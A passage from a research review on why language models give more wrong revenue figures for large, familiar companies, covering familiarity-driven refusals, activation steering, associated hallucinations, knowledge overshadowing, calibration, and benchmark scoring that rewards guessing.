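The Bielik models almost never acted on their familiarity signal. Among 2,520 answers about athletes, a third of them about people who don't exist, Brzezinka found two refusals and one hedged reply. The prompt's request for a one-sentence answer may discourage refusals, but with the same prompt, Google's Gemma-4-12B refused in all five samples for 7 of the 42 famous athletes, 28 of the obscure ones and 24 of the invented ones.

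*The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) reports a similar divide among a larger panel of models. Refusals were common for little-recognised names and close to zero for universally recognised ones, but one group of models never refused and wrote a confident biography for anybody.

If a model never abstains, its shares of right and wrong answers can't both rise. For example, a second study by Brzezinka (2026), *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, sorted real Polish names into ten groups by the number of views of their Wikipedia pages. The largest Bielik model answered correctly 6% of the time for the least popular group and 68% for the most popular. Because it never refused, its wrong answers fell from 94% to 32%. The mechanism in Haiku can produce the pattern in the revenue study only in a model that has learned both to recognise names and to refuse when it doesn't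 recognise one.

### Turning refusals on and off

Gemma-4-12B has learned both, so Brzezinka used it for a steering experiment. At one middle layer, he averaged the model's activity for famous athletes and subtracted the average for obscure and invented ones. He used the difference as a "familiarity direction", adding or subtracting different amounts of it while the model wrote its answers.

Steering towards "unfamiliar" raised the refusal rate for the 42 famous athletes from 0.24 to 1.00. Steering towards "familiar" lowered the rate for the 84 obscure and invented athletes from 0.73 to 0.00, and the model fluently made up biographies for them. Adding random directions of the same size never produced a refusal and often reduced the output to nonsense, so disturbing the model is not enough to explain the effect.

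This effect is much stronger than the one Ferrando and colleagues got from their known-name feature, but it comes from one model and one type of name. He also tested the direction on the same athletes he had used to calculate it, and applied it throughout the answer, whereas the natural signal would act while the model reads the question. The experiment shows that changing this activity changes refusals, but not that the model normally relies on it to the same degree.

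Other steering experiments suggest that the effect varies between models. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) found that adding a direction for knowledge-based refusals generally increased those refusals. The increase was largest in a Llama model, moderate in a Qwen model and smaller in a Gemma model.

Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, steered Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba. Pushing it towards refusal made most of its wrong answers begin like refusals, but only about a third became real refusals. Pushing it away from refusal mostly turned refusals into wrong answers, since this didn't supply the missing facts, and left already correct answers intact.

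### Does familiarity grow with popularity?

Name recognition can explain the effect of company size only if larger companies have more familiar names on average. The evidence for this is mixed.

In his second study, Brzezinka measured how closely familiarity followed page views among 1,200 real Polish names in twelve models. The average correlations were between 0.28 and 0.57 for models developed for Polish or further trained on it. They were at most 0.11 for the multilingual Gemma-4 and Qwen3 models. Gemma-4-12B, whose refusals he could turn fully on and off, had a correlation of only 0.09.

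One possible reason is that he trained the probe to separate the most popular names from invented ones, so it may have learned whether a name is real rather than how famous it is. In a pilot with the names from his first study, half of them famous and half obscure, the correlation averaged 0.75 across six models. A second possible reason is that many of the 1,200 names may be about equally unfamiliar to a model that has read little Polish. Further training on Polish text raised the correlation from 0.19 to 0.36 in a model built on Llama-3.1-8B, which supports this second reason.

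*Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) found a much closer relation using another measure, the probability that a model assigns to the text of a name. The correlation between this probability and page views averaged 0.70 over 22 models and ranged from 0.51 to 0.85. Models clearly learn how popular a name is. But the probability of a name is not the same as the signal that suppresses a refusal, and none of these studies showed that this signal rises steadily with popularity.

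The decision to answer may work more like a switch. Abstentions would then drop sharply somewhere between companies the model doesn't recognise and companies it does, and further increases in company size would make little difference. Shah and colleagues fitted a single slope for each model, which can't distinguish a sharp drop from a gradual one.

### Early commitment and late correction

A model may also answer because its internal signals against answering come too late or are too weak. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined this in ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using three question sets that each mixed answerable and unanswerable questions. Some unanswerable questions have no definite answer, and others come with a text that lacks the necessary information.

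Just before a model produces its first token, it has given every possible token a score. The researchers compared the best-scoring token that would begin an answer with the best-scoring token that would begin an abstention:

$$\text{margin} = \text{score of best answering token} - \text{score of best abstaining token}.$$

A positive margin means the model is about to answer, and the sign correctly predicted whether the models answered 97.6% of the time. Margins tended to be lower for unanswerable questions, so the models did detect a problem, but the margin was still positive for 27% of these questions on average.

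The group then looked for the components that produce the margin. They gave each attention head (a subunit of an attention layer) and each feed-forward part an adjustable setting. They tuned these settings to separate answerable from unanswerable questions as well as possible, then applied pressure to raise them all or lower them all. They counted a component as important if its setting resisted this pressure. In a typical model, about 5% of components met this test.

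Components that favoured answering tended to come in earlier layers than those that favoured abstaining. Counting from the first layer, there were more than twice as many answering components as abstaining ones about two thirds of the way through, and the totals evened out only near the end. Amplifying the abstaining components up to threefold reduced answers to unanswerable questions from 30% to 20%, but increased abstentions on answerable ones from 32% to 42%. The models still answered some unanswerable questions even when these components were amplified a thousandfold. Amplifying the answering components tenfold almost eliminated abstentions on answerable questions.

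The functions of the two groups of components partly overlap, though. Removing the answering components switched more decisions from abstaining to answering than the other way round, which is the opposite of what their name suggests. Nguyen and colleagues found that without these components the models became much worse at telling answerable from unanswerable questions.

A familiar company name could plausibly strengthen the model's early tendency to answer, and a later signal that the figure is missing could be too weak to reverse it. But the group didn't vary how familiar the names were, and their explanation expressly excludes wrong answers to answerable questions. Every question in the revenue study is answerable from the company's accounts.

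### One large company and one small one

Suppose someone asks a chat model for the 1985 revenue of Walmart and of a small pump maker that spent only six years on the stock market. If the model works like Claude 3.5 Haiku, it starts with a default push towards refusing both questions. Walmart's name activates features for a known company, which suppress that push. The model may then give the 1985 figure if its weights hold it, but if they don't, it may still produce a number that looks right for Walmart, perhaps one from another year. The pump maker's name activates no such features, so the model refuses.

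If asked about many different years, the model would give both correct and wrong figures for Walmart, but would mostly decline to answer for the pump maker. In the earlier formula, the familiar name raises the answer rate more than the model's knowledge of the figures justifies.

Recognising the name can't explain why GPT-4o declined to give share prices far more often when asked about years before 2014. The "known answer" features in Haiku might respond to the whole question, but Lindsey and colleagues did not vary the year.

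Kazei found that all 147 refusals by Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, came on questions about the period after its training data ended. The model refused none of the 296 questions about earlier events, although it got about two thirds of the obscure ones wrong. Sensitivity to the cutoff would not explain reluctance to answer questions about 1985, which is long before any current model's cutoff.

None of these experiments included a question about a company's revenue or measured how often a model refuses questions about companies. Company names appear only as illustrations. Ferrando and colleagues ran their features on sentences about companies such as FedEx and Honda to show that the features respond to many kinds of name. One of these sentences calls Walmart the world's largest company by revenue.

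Models may not treat companies like people. In his second study, Brzezinka found that Gemma-4-12B refused between 52% and 64% of the time when he asked about real athletes, writers and musicians, but only 3% of the time when he asked about cities. He attributes this difference to a special caution about biographies. If a model treated companies like cities, it would rarely refuse to answer even about an obscure company, so a famous name could hardly reduce refusals further. The models in the revenue study did abstain on many small companies, so they probably had some tendency to refuse that a familiar name could reduce, but no one has yet traced where that tendency comes from.

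## Wrong answers that come from what the model has learned

Recognising a company's name may explain why a model answers, but not which number it gives. A model trained on a lot of text about Apple has seen many figures next to the company's name. Apple's revenue in 2018 was $265.6 billion, but the training text also contains its revenue for other years, its 2018 profit ($59.5 billion), its market value (which passed $1 trillion that year) and the revenue of rivals such as Microsoft ($110.4 billion). When asked for Apple's 2018 revenue, the model could give any of these instead. For a small pump maker, the model has few such figures to confuse, so it has to make up a number or abstain.

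If this account is right, more text about a company makes the model more likely to recall the right figure, but also gives it more wrong figures that seem plausible.

### Associated and unassociated hallucinations

Cheang and colleagues tried to separate wrong answers that draw on knowledge of the subject from those that don't. Using facts about people from Wikidata, they wrote 12,293 unfinished sentences, such as "The name of the father of [person] is". Each left out a father, mother, spouse or date of birth. Two small models without chat training, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, completed the sentences.

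An associated hallucination is a wrong answer that depends on what the model has learned about the named subject, such as Chicago for Obama's birthplace, while an unassociated hallucination doesn't depend on that knowledge. In the researchers' example of the second kind, a model that has learned nothing about a Brenda Johnston might complete "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" with "Portland".

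To tell the two apart, the group reran each prompt while blocking attention to the person's name, so that information about the person could not reach the end of the sentence. They measured how much this changed the model's next-token probabilities. They labelled a wrong answer associated if the change was greater than the average for correct answers, and unassociated otherwise. Llama-3-8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones, so about 16% of its errors were associated.

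That share depends on a fairly strict cutoff. Many correct answers presumably fall below the average for correct answers, so some errors labelled unassociated may still draw on knowledge of the person. The method can also label an error associated when the model knows nothing about the person. For example, the model can guess that the father has the same surname, and blocking the name would change that guess too. As a further check, the researchers corrupted the model's internal activity at the name and at the last word. This affected associated hallucinations much as it affected correct answers, but affected unassociated ones much less.

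### How popularity changes the mix of errors

The table shows Llama-3-8B's answers about the least and most popular of three groups of people, with popularity measured by Wikipedia page views. The last two rows are calculated from the others.

| | Least popular | Most popular |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5% | 52% |
| Associated hallucination | 1% | 14% |
| Unassociated hallucination | 94% | 34% |
| All wrong answers | 95% | 48% |
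| Associated, as a share of wrong answers | 1% | 29% |

Associated hallucinations become much more common as people become more popular, even though total errors halve. Total errors must fall when correct answers rise, because abstentions aren't counted.

This result would be compatible with more wrong answers about larger companies if models that can decline to answer do so mainly when they would otherwise give an unassociated answer. Declining would then remove most errors about obscure subjects but leave many about famous ones.

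### Detecting and refusing each kind of error

Cheang and colleagues tested whether various signals can distinguish errors from correct answers. The scores below are AUROCs for Llama-3-8B (0.5 is chance).

| Signal | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Internal activity at the last word | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Internal activity at the name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
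| Agreement among five sampled answers | 0.62 | 0.84 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

Unassociated errors are easy to detect because they look alike inside the model. When a name contributes little information, the activity at the end of the sentence mostly reflects the wording of the prompt, which is the same for every unknown person. The model also spreads its probability over many possible answers. In associated errors, the name contributes a lot of information that differs from person to person, as it does in correct answers. The model also concentrates its probability on a few candidates.

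If revenue works the same way, an error about a famous company will be hard to detect using the model alone. For example, a model might give Apple's 1999 revenue when a user asks about 1997. It may assign this answer as high a probability as a correct one, and will often repeat the figure if asked again. Comparing the answer with Apple's accounts would reveal the error.

The group then trained Llama-3-8B to refuse, using 1,000 unassociated errors paired with refusals and 1,000 correct answers to keep. On new questions, the model refused 82% of those that had led to unassociated errors, but only 28% of those that had led to associated ones. It also refused 29.5% of the questions it had previously answered correctly, about the same rate as for associated errors. A separate copy trained on associated errors did little better, refusing only 33% of the test questions that had led to such errors.

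Applying these rates to the popularity groups gives a rough idea of how refusal training could change the pattern. The middle row of the table uses the rates for the model trained on unassociated errors. The bottom row shows the result if better training raised refusals of unassociated errors to 95% and left the other two rates unchanged. Both rows are calculated on the assumption that the rates are the same for obscure and famous people.

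| | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No refusals | 5% → 52% | 95% → 48% | 0% → 0% |
| 82% of unassociated errors refused | 4% → 37% | 18% → 16% | 79% → 47% |
| 95% of unassociated errors refused | 4% → 37% | 5% → 12% | 91% → 52% |

At a refusal rate of 82%, the share of wrong answers barely changes with popularity. Above about 84%, wrong answers are more common for more popular people, as in the revenue study. Refusal training that works well on unknown subjects could therefore produce this pattern, even though it reduces errors for everyone. Associated errors alone would not produce it, because total errors fell as popularity rose in the test without refusals.

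The calculation covers only one small model and facts about people, but *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) reports similar difficulties in controlled experiments on false associations in training data. The resulting errors were often highly confident and hard to detect, and neither larger models nor refusal training eliminated them.

The revenue study also hints at which associations matter. By the earlier estimates, GPT-4o's near misses became more common as companies got larger, while its errors of more than 20% became less common. A company's profit, its market value or a rival's revenue will usually be more than 20% away from the right figure, so if associations explain the near misses, they are probably with closer figures, such as revenue from a neighbouring year. Larger associated errors could still be increasing if unassociated ones are falling faster, as they did in the test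 on people.

### When a common fact displaces a rarer one

*The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies how a frequently stated fact can crowd out a similar but rarer one. For example, when asked for a famous singer in North Korea, a model answered "Kim Jong Un", apparently because "North Korea" outweighed "singer". When DeepSeek-V3 was asked who wrote a paper with "Scaling Laws" in its title, its answer included Kaplan, who wrote a different and better-known paper on scaling laws.

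The group trained models from scratch on artificial statements in which two sets shared most of their words but had different answers. They varied how many times more common one set was than the other, from 2 to 100 times. Call this ratio $P$. They then measured

$$R = \frac{\text{how often the common answer appears for the rare question}}{\text{how often it appears for the common question}}$$

and found that $R$ rose in a straight line with the logarithm of $P$:

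$$R = \alpha \log\frac{P}{P_c},$$

where $\alpha$ and $P_c$ are constants. Each tenfold increase in the ratio therefore adds the same amount to $R$. Overshadowing also increased with the size of the model and with the amount of shared wording relative to the detail that distinguished the two questions.

A question about Apple's revenue in 1987 differs from one about 2018 only in the year. If the training text states the 2018 figure thousands of times and the 1987 figure twice, the model could answer the 1987 question with the 2018 figure. A small company's 1987 revenue may also appear only twice, but its other figures would be rare too, and so less likely to displace it. Overshadowing therefore adds to the frequency account that text about a company's well-known years can make its obscure years harder to recall.

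The model may still have stored the rare fact. Zhang and colleagues tried a correction that runs the question a second time with the overlooked detail hidden, then scores each candidate answer $y$ by

$$\log p(y \mid \text{full question}) - \log p(y \mid \text{question with the detail hidden}).$$

The correction favours answers that depend on the hidden detail, which for revenue would be the year. On the group's own test of overshadowing, it raised Mistral-7B's share of correct answers from 21.6% to 49.5%. The correction supplies no new facts, so the model must already have stored many of the answers it had been getting wrong.

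However, the revenue study gives little direct support for overshadowing. Overshadowing should be worst for old, rarely mentioned years, but wrong figures made up a larger share of the models' failures for recent years. Within both the Llama and GPT-4o families, wrong answers rose more steeply with company size in the smaller model, whereas larger models overshadowed more in the artificial experiments. Neither comparison is decisive, because models abstain more on old years and larger models know more facts.

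Errors on ordinary questions show a similar but less consistent pattern. In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) asked models for the directors of films, the performers of songs and the birthplaces of basketball players. About 40% to 70% of the wrong answers were more popular than the right ones, and 20% to 40% appeared more often than the right ones in the same Wikipedia articles as the subject of the question. For example, a model might name a film's producer instead of its director.

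ChatGPT's tendency to give popular answers is clearest in the basketball questions, where its wrong answers were often one of a few well-known cities. But when it got a film's director wrong, it typically named someone less well known than the real director. The median wrong director had pages in 5 language editions of Wikipedia, compared with 21 for the right one. Popularity therefore can't explain every error, and it may have more influence when there are only a few obvious answers.

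### Company names in news headlines

Knowledge of a company can also affect how a model reads text about it. For *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis* (2023), Glasserman and Lin gave GPT-3.5 news headlines and asked whether each was good, bad or uncertain for the company's share price. They repeated the test with the company's name and products replaced by "Blahblahblah". They compared the two versions by calculating the returns from buying shares after a "good" answer and betting against them after a "bad" one.

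Removing the companies' names from the headlines improved the results even for the period covered by the model's training data, when the names could have helped the model recall what happened to the shares afterwards. For Reuters headlines about companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, the average daily return rose from 0.107% to 0.138%. Glasserman and Lin call the harm from the model's general knowledge of the companies a distraction effect, and concluded that it outweighed the benefit from the model's knowledge of later events.

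One headline reported that Facebook did not plan to extend a European privacy law worldwide. GPT-3.5 judged this good for the company when the headline included Facebook's name, but bad when the name was left out. The shares fell by 0.6% in the short term but rose by more than 25% over the quarter, so what the model had learned about Facebook's longer-term success may have influenced its answer.

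The next table, calculated from the published results, shows how often the model's answers about the Reuters headlines matched the direction the shares moved.

| | Right | Wrong | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name removed | 13% | 13% | 74% |
| Name included | 17% | 16% | 67% |

The model gave more right answers and more wrong answers when it was given the name, and about half of its definite answers were right with or without it. This resembles the revenue result. Only the identifying words changed in this comparison, so the name made the model answer more often without making its answers more accurate.

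A second set of headlines, collected from the web, covered many smaller companies. In this set, including the company's name reduced the share of definite answers from 55% to 37%. That would fit the idea that an unfamiliar name makes a model hold back, but the data look odd. When removing the name turned an "uncertain" answer into a definite one, the new answer was wrong about 94% of the time, whereas random guesses should be wrong about half the time.

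For the same web headlines, GPT-3.5 gave definite answers more often about larger companies. The average market value was $35 billion for companies it rated "good" and $42 billion for those it rated "bad", but $18 billion for the rest. The difference persisted for news published after the model's training data ended, so memory of later share prices cannot be the whole cause. But news about large companies may also be easier to judge. Separating this from the effect of the name would require comparing how often the model gives definite answers with and without names at each company size.

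*Anonymization and Information Loss* (2025) argues that removing names can also remove useful information. If a headline reports 10,000 job cuts, for example, a reader needs to know the company's size to judge how serious they are. This loss should make anonymised headlines harder to judge, so it can't explain why they led to better returns. A model may also guess the hidden name, so some distraction may remain after the name is removed. In *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, a survey of trading systems, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe research in which models recovered company names from small clues.

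### Famous wrong answers about scientists

Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, found that models made fewer mistakes when the wrong option was more famous than the right one. If fame alone attracted wrong answers, they should have made more. The researchers wrote 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gave a description that fitted both scientists, then a fact that ruled one out. For example, one question asked models to choose between Albert Einstein and Edward Witten, and the deciding fact was that the person had never received the Nobel Prize in Physics.

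The group tested four models, each at two levels of reasoning. They measured a scientist's fame by combining the length of their Wikipedia page with its number of views and external links. In all eight tests, the error rate was lower when the wrong scientist was the more famous one. GPT-5.2 at its higher setting had an error rate of 8.2% in those cases and 13.5% in the others. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at its lower setting, the rates were 17.4% and 34.2%.

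One likely reason is that models have learned more about famous scientists and can therefore rule them out more easily. A model that has learned about Einstein's Nobel Prize can rule him out without having learned much about Witten. The results support this, because when a model got only one of two separate factual questions about the pair right, it made more mistakes if the one it missed was about the scientist it should have ruled out.

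The scientists test is good evidence against a simple preference for famous names, but it doesn't rule out associated hallucinations about famous companies. It varied how famous the wrong answer was, while the revenue study varied how famous the subject was. The wrong answers in the revenue study are numbers, and a model asked for Apple's 1997 revenue has no comparable fact to rule out the 1999 figure. The scientists test also made the model choose between two names, so it can't show whether fame makes a model less likely to abstain.

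Hu and colleagues instead attribute the errors to associations between people and particular awards, institutions or roles. Depending on the model, 36% to 80% of errors were on pairs for which the model had answered both separate factual questions correctly. Some of those correct answers were probably lucky guesses, since the questions were yes-or-no. But when the researchers supplied profiles of both scientists, the highest error rate fell from 37% to 3%. The models could compare the candidates when given the facts, but often failed to recall and use those facts on their own.

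### The type of fact requested

A model can also produce plausible wrong answers without having learned anything about the subject. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked four models about fictional subjects, with 200 questions for each of 15 types of fact. One model, for example, placed the fictional Tedoso Hall in the United States. Whether a model invented an answer or refused depended strongly on the type of fact.

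The researchers explain this by how a model represents each type of fact. They looked for a single rule of the form

$$\hat{o} = Ws + b$$

that would convert the model's internal representation of a subject, $s$, into an estimate of its representation of the answer, $\hat{o}$. The same $W$ and $b$ had to work for every subject. They measured how much closer the estimate was than $s$ itself to the representation of the right answer. This improvement was 0.94 for the country of a landmark but only 0.62 for the chief executive of a company. Across the 15 types, the correlation between this score and the rate of invented answers was between 0.58 and 0.84, depending on the model.

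Where one rule works well for a type of fact, a model can apply it to an unknown subject and get a plausible answer, even if it has learned nothing about that subject. Models also answered questions about real subjects more accurately for these types of fact. The same type of fact can therefore lead to both more correct answers about known subjects and more invented answers about unknown ones. This is only a correlation, and part of it may be due to some answers being easier to guess, since there are few countries but many possible chief executives. Lu and colleagues found that the correlation remained after simple controls for the range of answers, but they couldn't fully separate the two explanations.

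These results may help explain why some models answer revenue questions more readily than others overall, but not why models give more wrong figures for larger companies. Shah and colleagues always asked for the same type of fact, so the type can't explain a difference between companies unless it interacts with something else, such as how familiar the name is. The researchers also compared invention with refusal only for invented subjects, so it's unclear whether the relation is as strong for a real company that the model recognises.

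## Confidence, and training that rewards a guess

The questions in the revenue study differ only in the company and the year, so something about large companies must make models answer more often. Shah and colleagues suggest that models are more confident about these companies. To test this, researchers need to measure a model's confidence and determine whether it is justified.

### Measuring confidence

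Researchers commonly measure a model's confidence by the probability of the answer's tokens, the confidence stated in its output, or the agreement among repeated samples. They can also ask the model whether its answer is true and use the probability it assigns to "true".

Token probabilities are hard to use as a measure of confidence in revenue answers. "$40 billion", "$40.2 billion" and "$41 billion" are different texts, but all three could fall within 10% of the recorded figure. A model may spread its probability over many such figures, so the probability of any one figure understates the chance that it will be marked correct. Agreement between sampled answers is easier to adapt, because researchers can count how many of the figures lie within 10% of one another.

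Chauhan (2026), in *DECK*, compared 15 measures, some of which use a second model as a judge. Two of the models tested, GPT-4o and Llama-3-8B, were also in the revenue study. The table gives each measure's AUROC for separating correct answers from wrong ones (0.5 is chance) on 499 questions about subjects that range from obscure to famous.

| Measure | GPT-4o | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 0.754 | 0.623 |
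| Probability the model gives to its answer being true | 0.795 | 0.695 |
| The model's own rating of its answer | 0.643 | 0.624 |
| Similarity of sampled answers | 0.774 | 0.666 |

All of these measures help predict whether an answer is right, and they do so better for GPT-4o than for Llama-3-8B. But a high AUROC doesn't show that a model is calibrated. If a model gave 99% confidence to every correct answer and 95% to every wrong one, its AUROC would be a perfect 1, but it would be far too confident in its wrong answers.

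### When a guess pays

Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer, nothing for an abstention and minus $k$ points for a wrong answer. If a model has probability $c$ of being right, its expected score from answering is

$$c - k(1-c),$$

which is above zero when

$$c > \frac{k}{1+k}.$$

With a penalty of one point for a wrong answer, answering raises the expected score only when confidence is above 50%. With a penalty of three points the threshold is 75%, and with nine points it is 90%. With no penalty, any chance of being right makes a guess worthwhile.

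Kalai and colleagues argue that most tests of language models penalize a wrong answer no more than "I don't know", so developers who aim for high scores produce models that guess. Of the ten widely used benchmarks they checked, nine grade answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth may give partial credit for it, but a fair answer with invented details could still score higher. This is good evidence that the incentive exists, but the group did not run a training experiment to measure how much it changes a model's behavior.

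They propose that each question should state its confidence threshold, for example by telling the model the penalty for a mistake and asking it to answer only if it is more than 75% confident. Without such an instruction, as in the revenue study, the model's threshold comes from its training.

Some newer benchmarks give credit for answering "I don't know". Robertson and colleagues give that answer one point out of three, and give none to a description of the wrong subject. A description of the right subject earns one point for each of three facts it gets right, so a model scores higher by attempting a description only if it would get more than one fact right on average.

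In their slides, Shah and colleagues cite OpenAI for the claim that hallucinations are "statistically inevitable". Kalai and colleagues limit this claim to models that have only been pretrained, which are bound to invent some answers about facts that are rare in the training text. A system could avoid hallucinating by answering a fixed list of questions from a database and replying "I don't know" to everything else.

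This reward is the same for small and large companies, so it can't explain the effect of company size by itself. To reproduce the finding, a model must abstain on some questions and have different levels of confidence for small and large companies.

### How a calibrated model can produce the finding

Confidence can differ in this way even in a perfectly calibrated model, whose answers are right exactly as often as its confidence implies. The table shows a hypothetical distribution of such a model's confidence.

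| Confidence in the figure | Questions about small companies | Questions about large companies |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 20% |
| 50% | 10% | 50% |
| 95% | 0% | 30% |

Suppose the model gives a figure only when its confidence is above 40%. It then answers 10% of questions about small companies and gets half of those answers right, so it answers 5% of these questions correctly and 5% incorrectly.

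The model answers 80% of questions about large companies. Its answers with 50% confidence are correct for 25% of all these questions and wrong for another 25%. Its answers with 95% confidence are correct for 28.5% and wrong for 1.5%. In total, the model answers 53.5% of the questions correctly and 26.5% incorrectly.

Wrong answers are therefore about five times as common for large companies, although the model is never overconfident. Shah and colleagues conclude in their slides that "high accuracy does not imply low risk", which is true here of the risk per question. But when the model does give a figure, the figure is wrong 50% of the time for small companies and only 33% of the time for large ones.

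The pattern depends on the threshold. The next table keeps the same confidence levels and changes only the penalty for a wrong answer. Each cell gives the result for small companies, then for large ones.

| Penalty | Threshold | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 9.5% → 54.5% | 90.5% → 45.5% | 0% → 0% |
| 2/3 of a point | 40% | 5% → 53.5% | 5% → 26.5% | 90% → 20% |
| 3 points | 75% | 0% → 28.5% | 0% → 1.5% | 100% → 70% |

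With no penalty, wrong answers fall by half as companies get larger. At a threshold of 75%, they rise with company size but are rare even for large companies.

More generally, let $f(q)$ be the density of questions at confidence $q$ for companies of a given size, and let $t$ be the threshold. For a calibrated model,

$$\text{wrong} = \int_t^1 (1-q)\,f(q)\,dq.$$

Questions just above the threshold add the most to this total. A model will therefore tend to give more wrong answers about a large company than a small one if many questions are slightly above the threshold for the large company but below it for the small one.

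Revenue questions could easily produce such moderate confidence. A model that only roughly remembers a company's sales still has a fair chance of getting within 10% of the correct figure, and GPT-4o's estimated near misses were more common for larger companies.

### A separate test for overconfidence

The shares of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions cannot show whether a model is overconfident, because overestimating every chance of being right has the same effect as lowering the threshold for answering. One model might correctly estimate its chance of being right and answer whenever that chance is at least 40%. Another might require 60% but mistake a 40% chance for a 60% one. If both have learned the same facts, they will answer the same questions and make the same mistakes.

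To detect overconfidence specific to large companies, researchers would have to compare accuracy at equal confidence. For example, they could take all the figures that a model gives with about 70% confidence. If 70% of them are right for both small and large companies, the model's higher confidence about large companies is justified. If 70% are right for small companies but only 50% for large ones, something about large companies, possibly their familiar names, is raising confidence without raising accuracy.

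A single calibration score for all companies could hide this problem, because a model might be overconfident about large companies and underconfident about small ones, and the two errors could cancel out in the average.

OpenAI's calibration charts for GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, give some reason to expect overconfidence in chat models generally. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning. The charts do not show whether calibration worsened more for well-known subjects.

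### A company name and a date

*A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2025), which examines when a model's financial forecasts rely on remembered outcomes, comes close to measuring how readily a model answers questions about companies. In the June 2026 version of the paper, the researchers gave Llama-3.3-70B a company's name, its ticker (the short code for its shares) and a date, with no news or other information. They asked whether the share price rose or fell that day and told the model to reply "up", "down" or "unknown". They then recorded the probability the model assigned to each word.

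The combined probability of "up" and "down" shows how readily the model answers instead of choosing "unknown". It averaged 41% across 91,357 cases from 2012 to 2023, but was near zero in about 42% of cases and at least 95% in 23%. The average reached about 88% in 2020, when the pandemic brought heavy news coverage of the markets.

For dates in 2024, after its training data ended, the model gave "up" and "down" a combined probability below 0.01% in every case. It presumably still recognised most of the names, so recognising a name is not enough to make it answer. It may have had no memory of those days, or it may have learned a general rule against answering questions about recent dates.

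The type of fact also matters. When Gao and colleagues asked whether a company's capital spending rose or fell in a particular quarter, the average probability of "up" or "down" was only 2.8%, even for periods covered by the training data.

The share price results also allow a rough check of calibration. Subtracting the probability of "down" from that of "up" gives a number between −1 and 1. If the model were calibrated, the daily return should be higher by at least the average size of a daily price move when this number is higher by 1. The published percentiles imply that the average move was at least 0.85%, but in the group's regression the return was only 0.26 percentage points higher.

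The model's recall therefore contained some real information, but much less than its probabilities implied, which suggests overconfidence. The comparison is inexact because the regression removes price movements shared by the whole market on a given day, and the model may have remembered some of those.

Another result shows that a high probability can mean little. When the group gave the model a news headline and asked whether it was good, bad or neutral for the share price, the model's chosen answer had an average probability of 98.6%. The average was the same for 2024, when the model could not have memorised what happened next. Its forecasts still tended to be better when this probability was higher, so the small differences near 100% were somewhat informative.

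Gao and colleagues split their recall results by year and by the model's readiness to answer, but not by company size. An earlier version of the paper does report results by size, using a different measure of how familiar a headline's text was to the model. It attributes the model's better forecasts for small companies largely to memorised outcomes. This finding is about how much memory helped the forecasts, so it does not show whether the model answers more readily about large companies.

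### Confident and repeated answers

Chauhan's study gives more direct evidence that confidence rises with popularity. It combines the probability of an answer with the agreement among five samples, which produces four groups:

| | Answers vary | Answers agree |
|---|---|---|
| **High probability** | Drift | Entrenched |
| **Low probability** | Confabulation | Knotted |

Neither measure can detect an entrenched error.

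The next table compares answers about 115 rare subjects (at most 100 Wikipedia page views a month) with answers about 45 popular ones (at least 10,000). Each cell gives the share for rare subjects, then for popular ones.

| Model | High probability, answers agree | Low probability, answers vary |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 13% → 87% | 50% → 4% |
| GPT-4o | 30% → 67% | 38% → 9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% → 53% | 38% → 16% |

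All three models were more often confident and consistent in their answers about popular subjects. Chauhan compared each group with subjects of medium popularity, and the popular group differed clearly from them only for Llama-3-8B. The other two models were already often confident and consistent about the medium-popularity subjects. The difference between the popular and rare groups, calculated from the published shares, is statistically significant for all three models, although 45 questions is a small sample.

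These figures do not show that models are overconfident about popular subjects. The shares include correct answers as well as wrong ones, although Chauhan calls the four groups types of hallucination. Models presumably get more of the popular questions right, and correct answers tend to be confident and repeated. To test whether confidence rises faster than accuracy, one would have to compare the accuracy of equally confident answers about rare and popular subjects.

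Models can also be confident about obscure subjects. When asked for the occupation of a little-known person, GPT-4o and Gemini sometimes gave a common answer such as "politician" and repeated it with high probability. In a separate test with 500 unanswerable questions, Llama-3-8B expressed no uncertainty in 93% of its replies, and 62% of all its replies were both confident and repeated. High confidence in a revenue figure is therefore weak evidence that the model has stored it.

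### How readily current models guess

Current models differ greatly in how readily they guess. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis publishes the share of each model's failures on its AA-Omniscience test that are wrong answers. The figure for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026), and the others from its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026).

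| Model | Wrong, per failure |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

All these developers face much the same public benchmarks, so a general reward for guessing can't explain such large differences. Each developer's own training choices probably matter a lot.

The results of repeating the revenue study would therefore depend heavily on which models the researchers chose. If Gemini 4 Argon were as cautious about revenue as it is on this benchmark, it would give wrong figures for at most 4% of all questions. Even if those errors were concentrated on large companies, few users would see one. GPT-6.2 Astra could show a much larger increase in errors on large companies, unless it already knew most of the figures.

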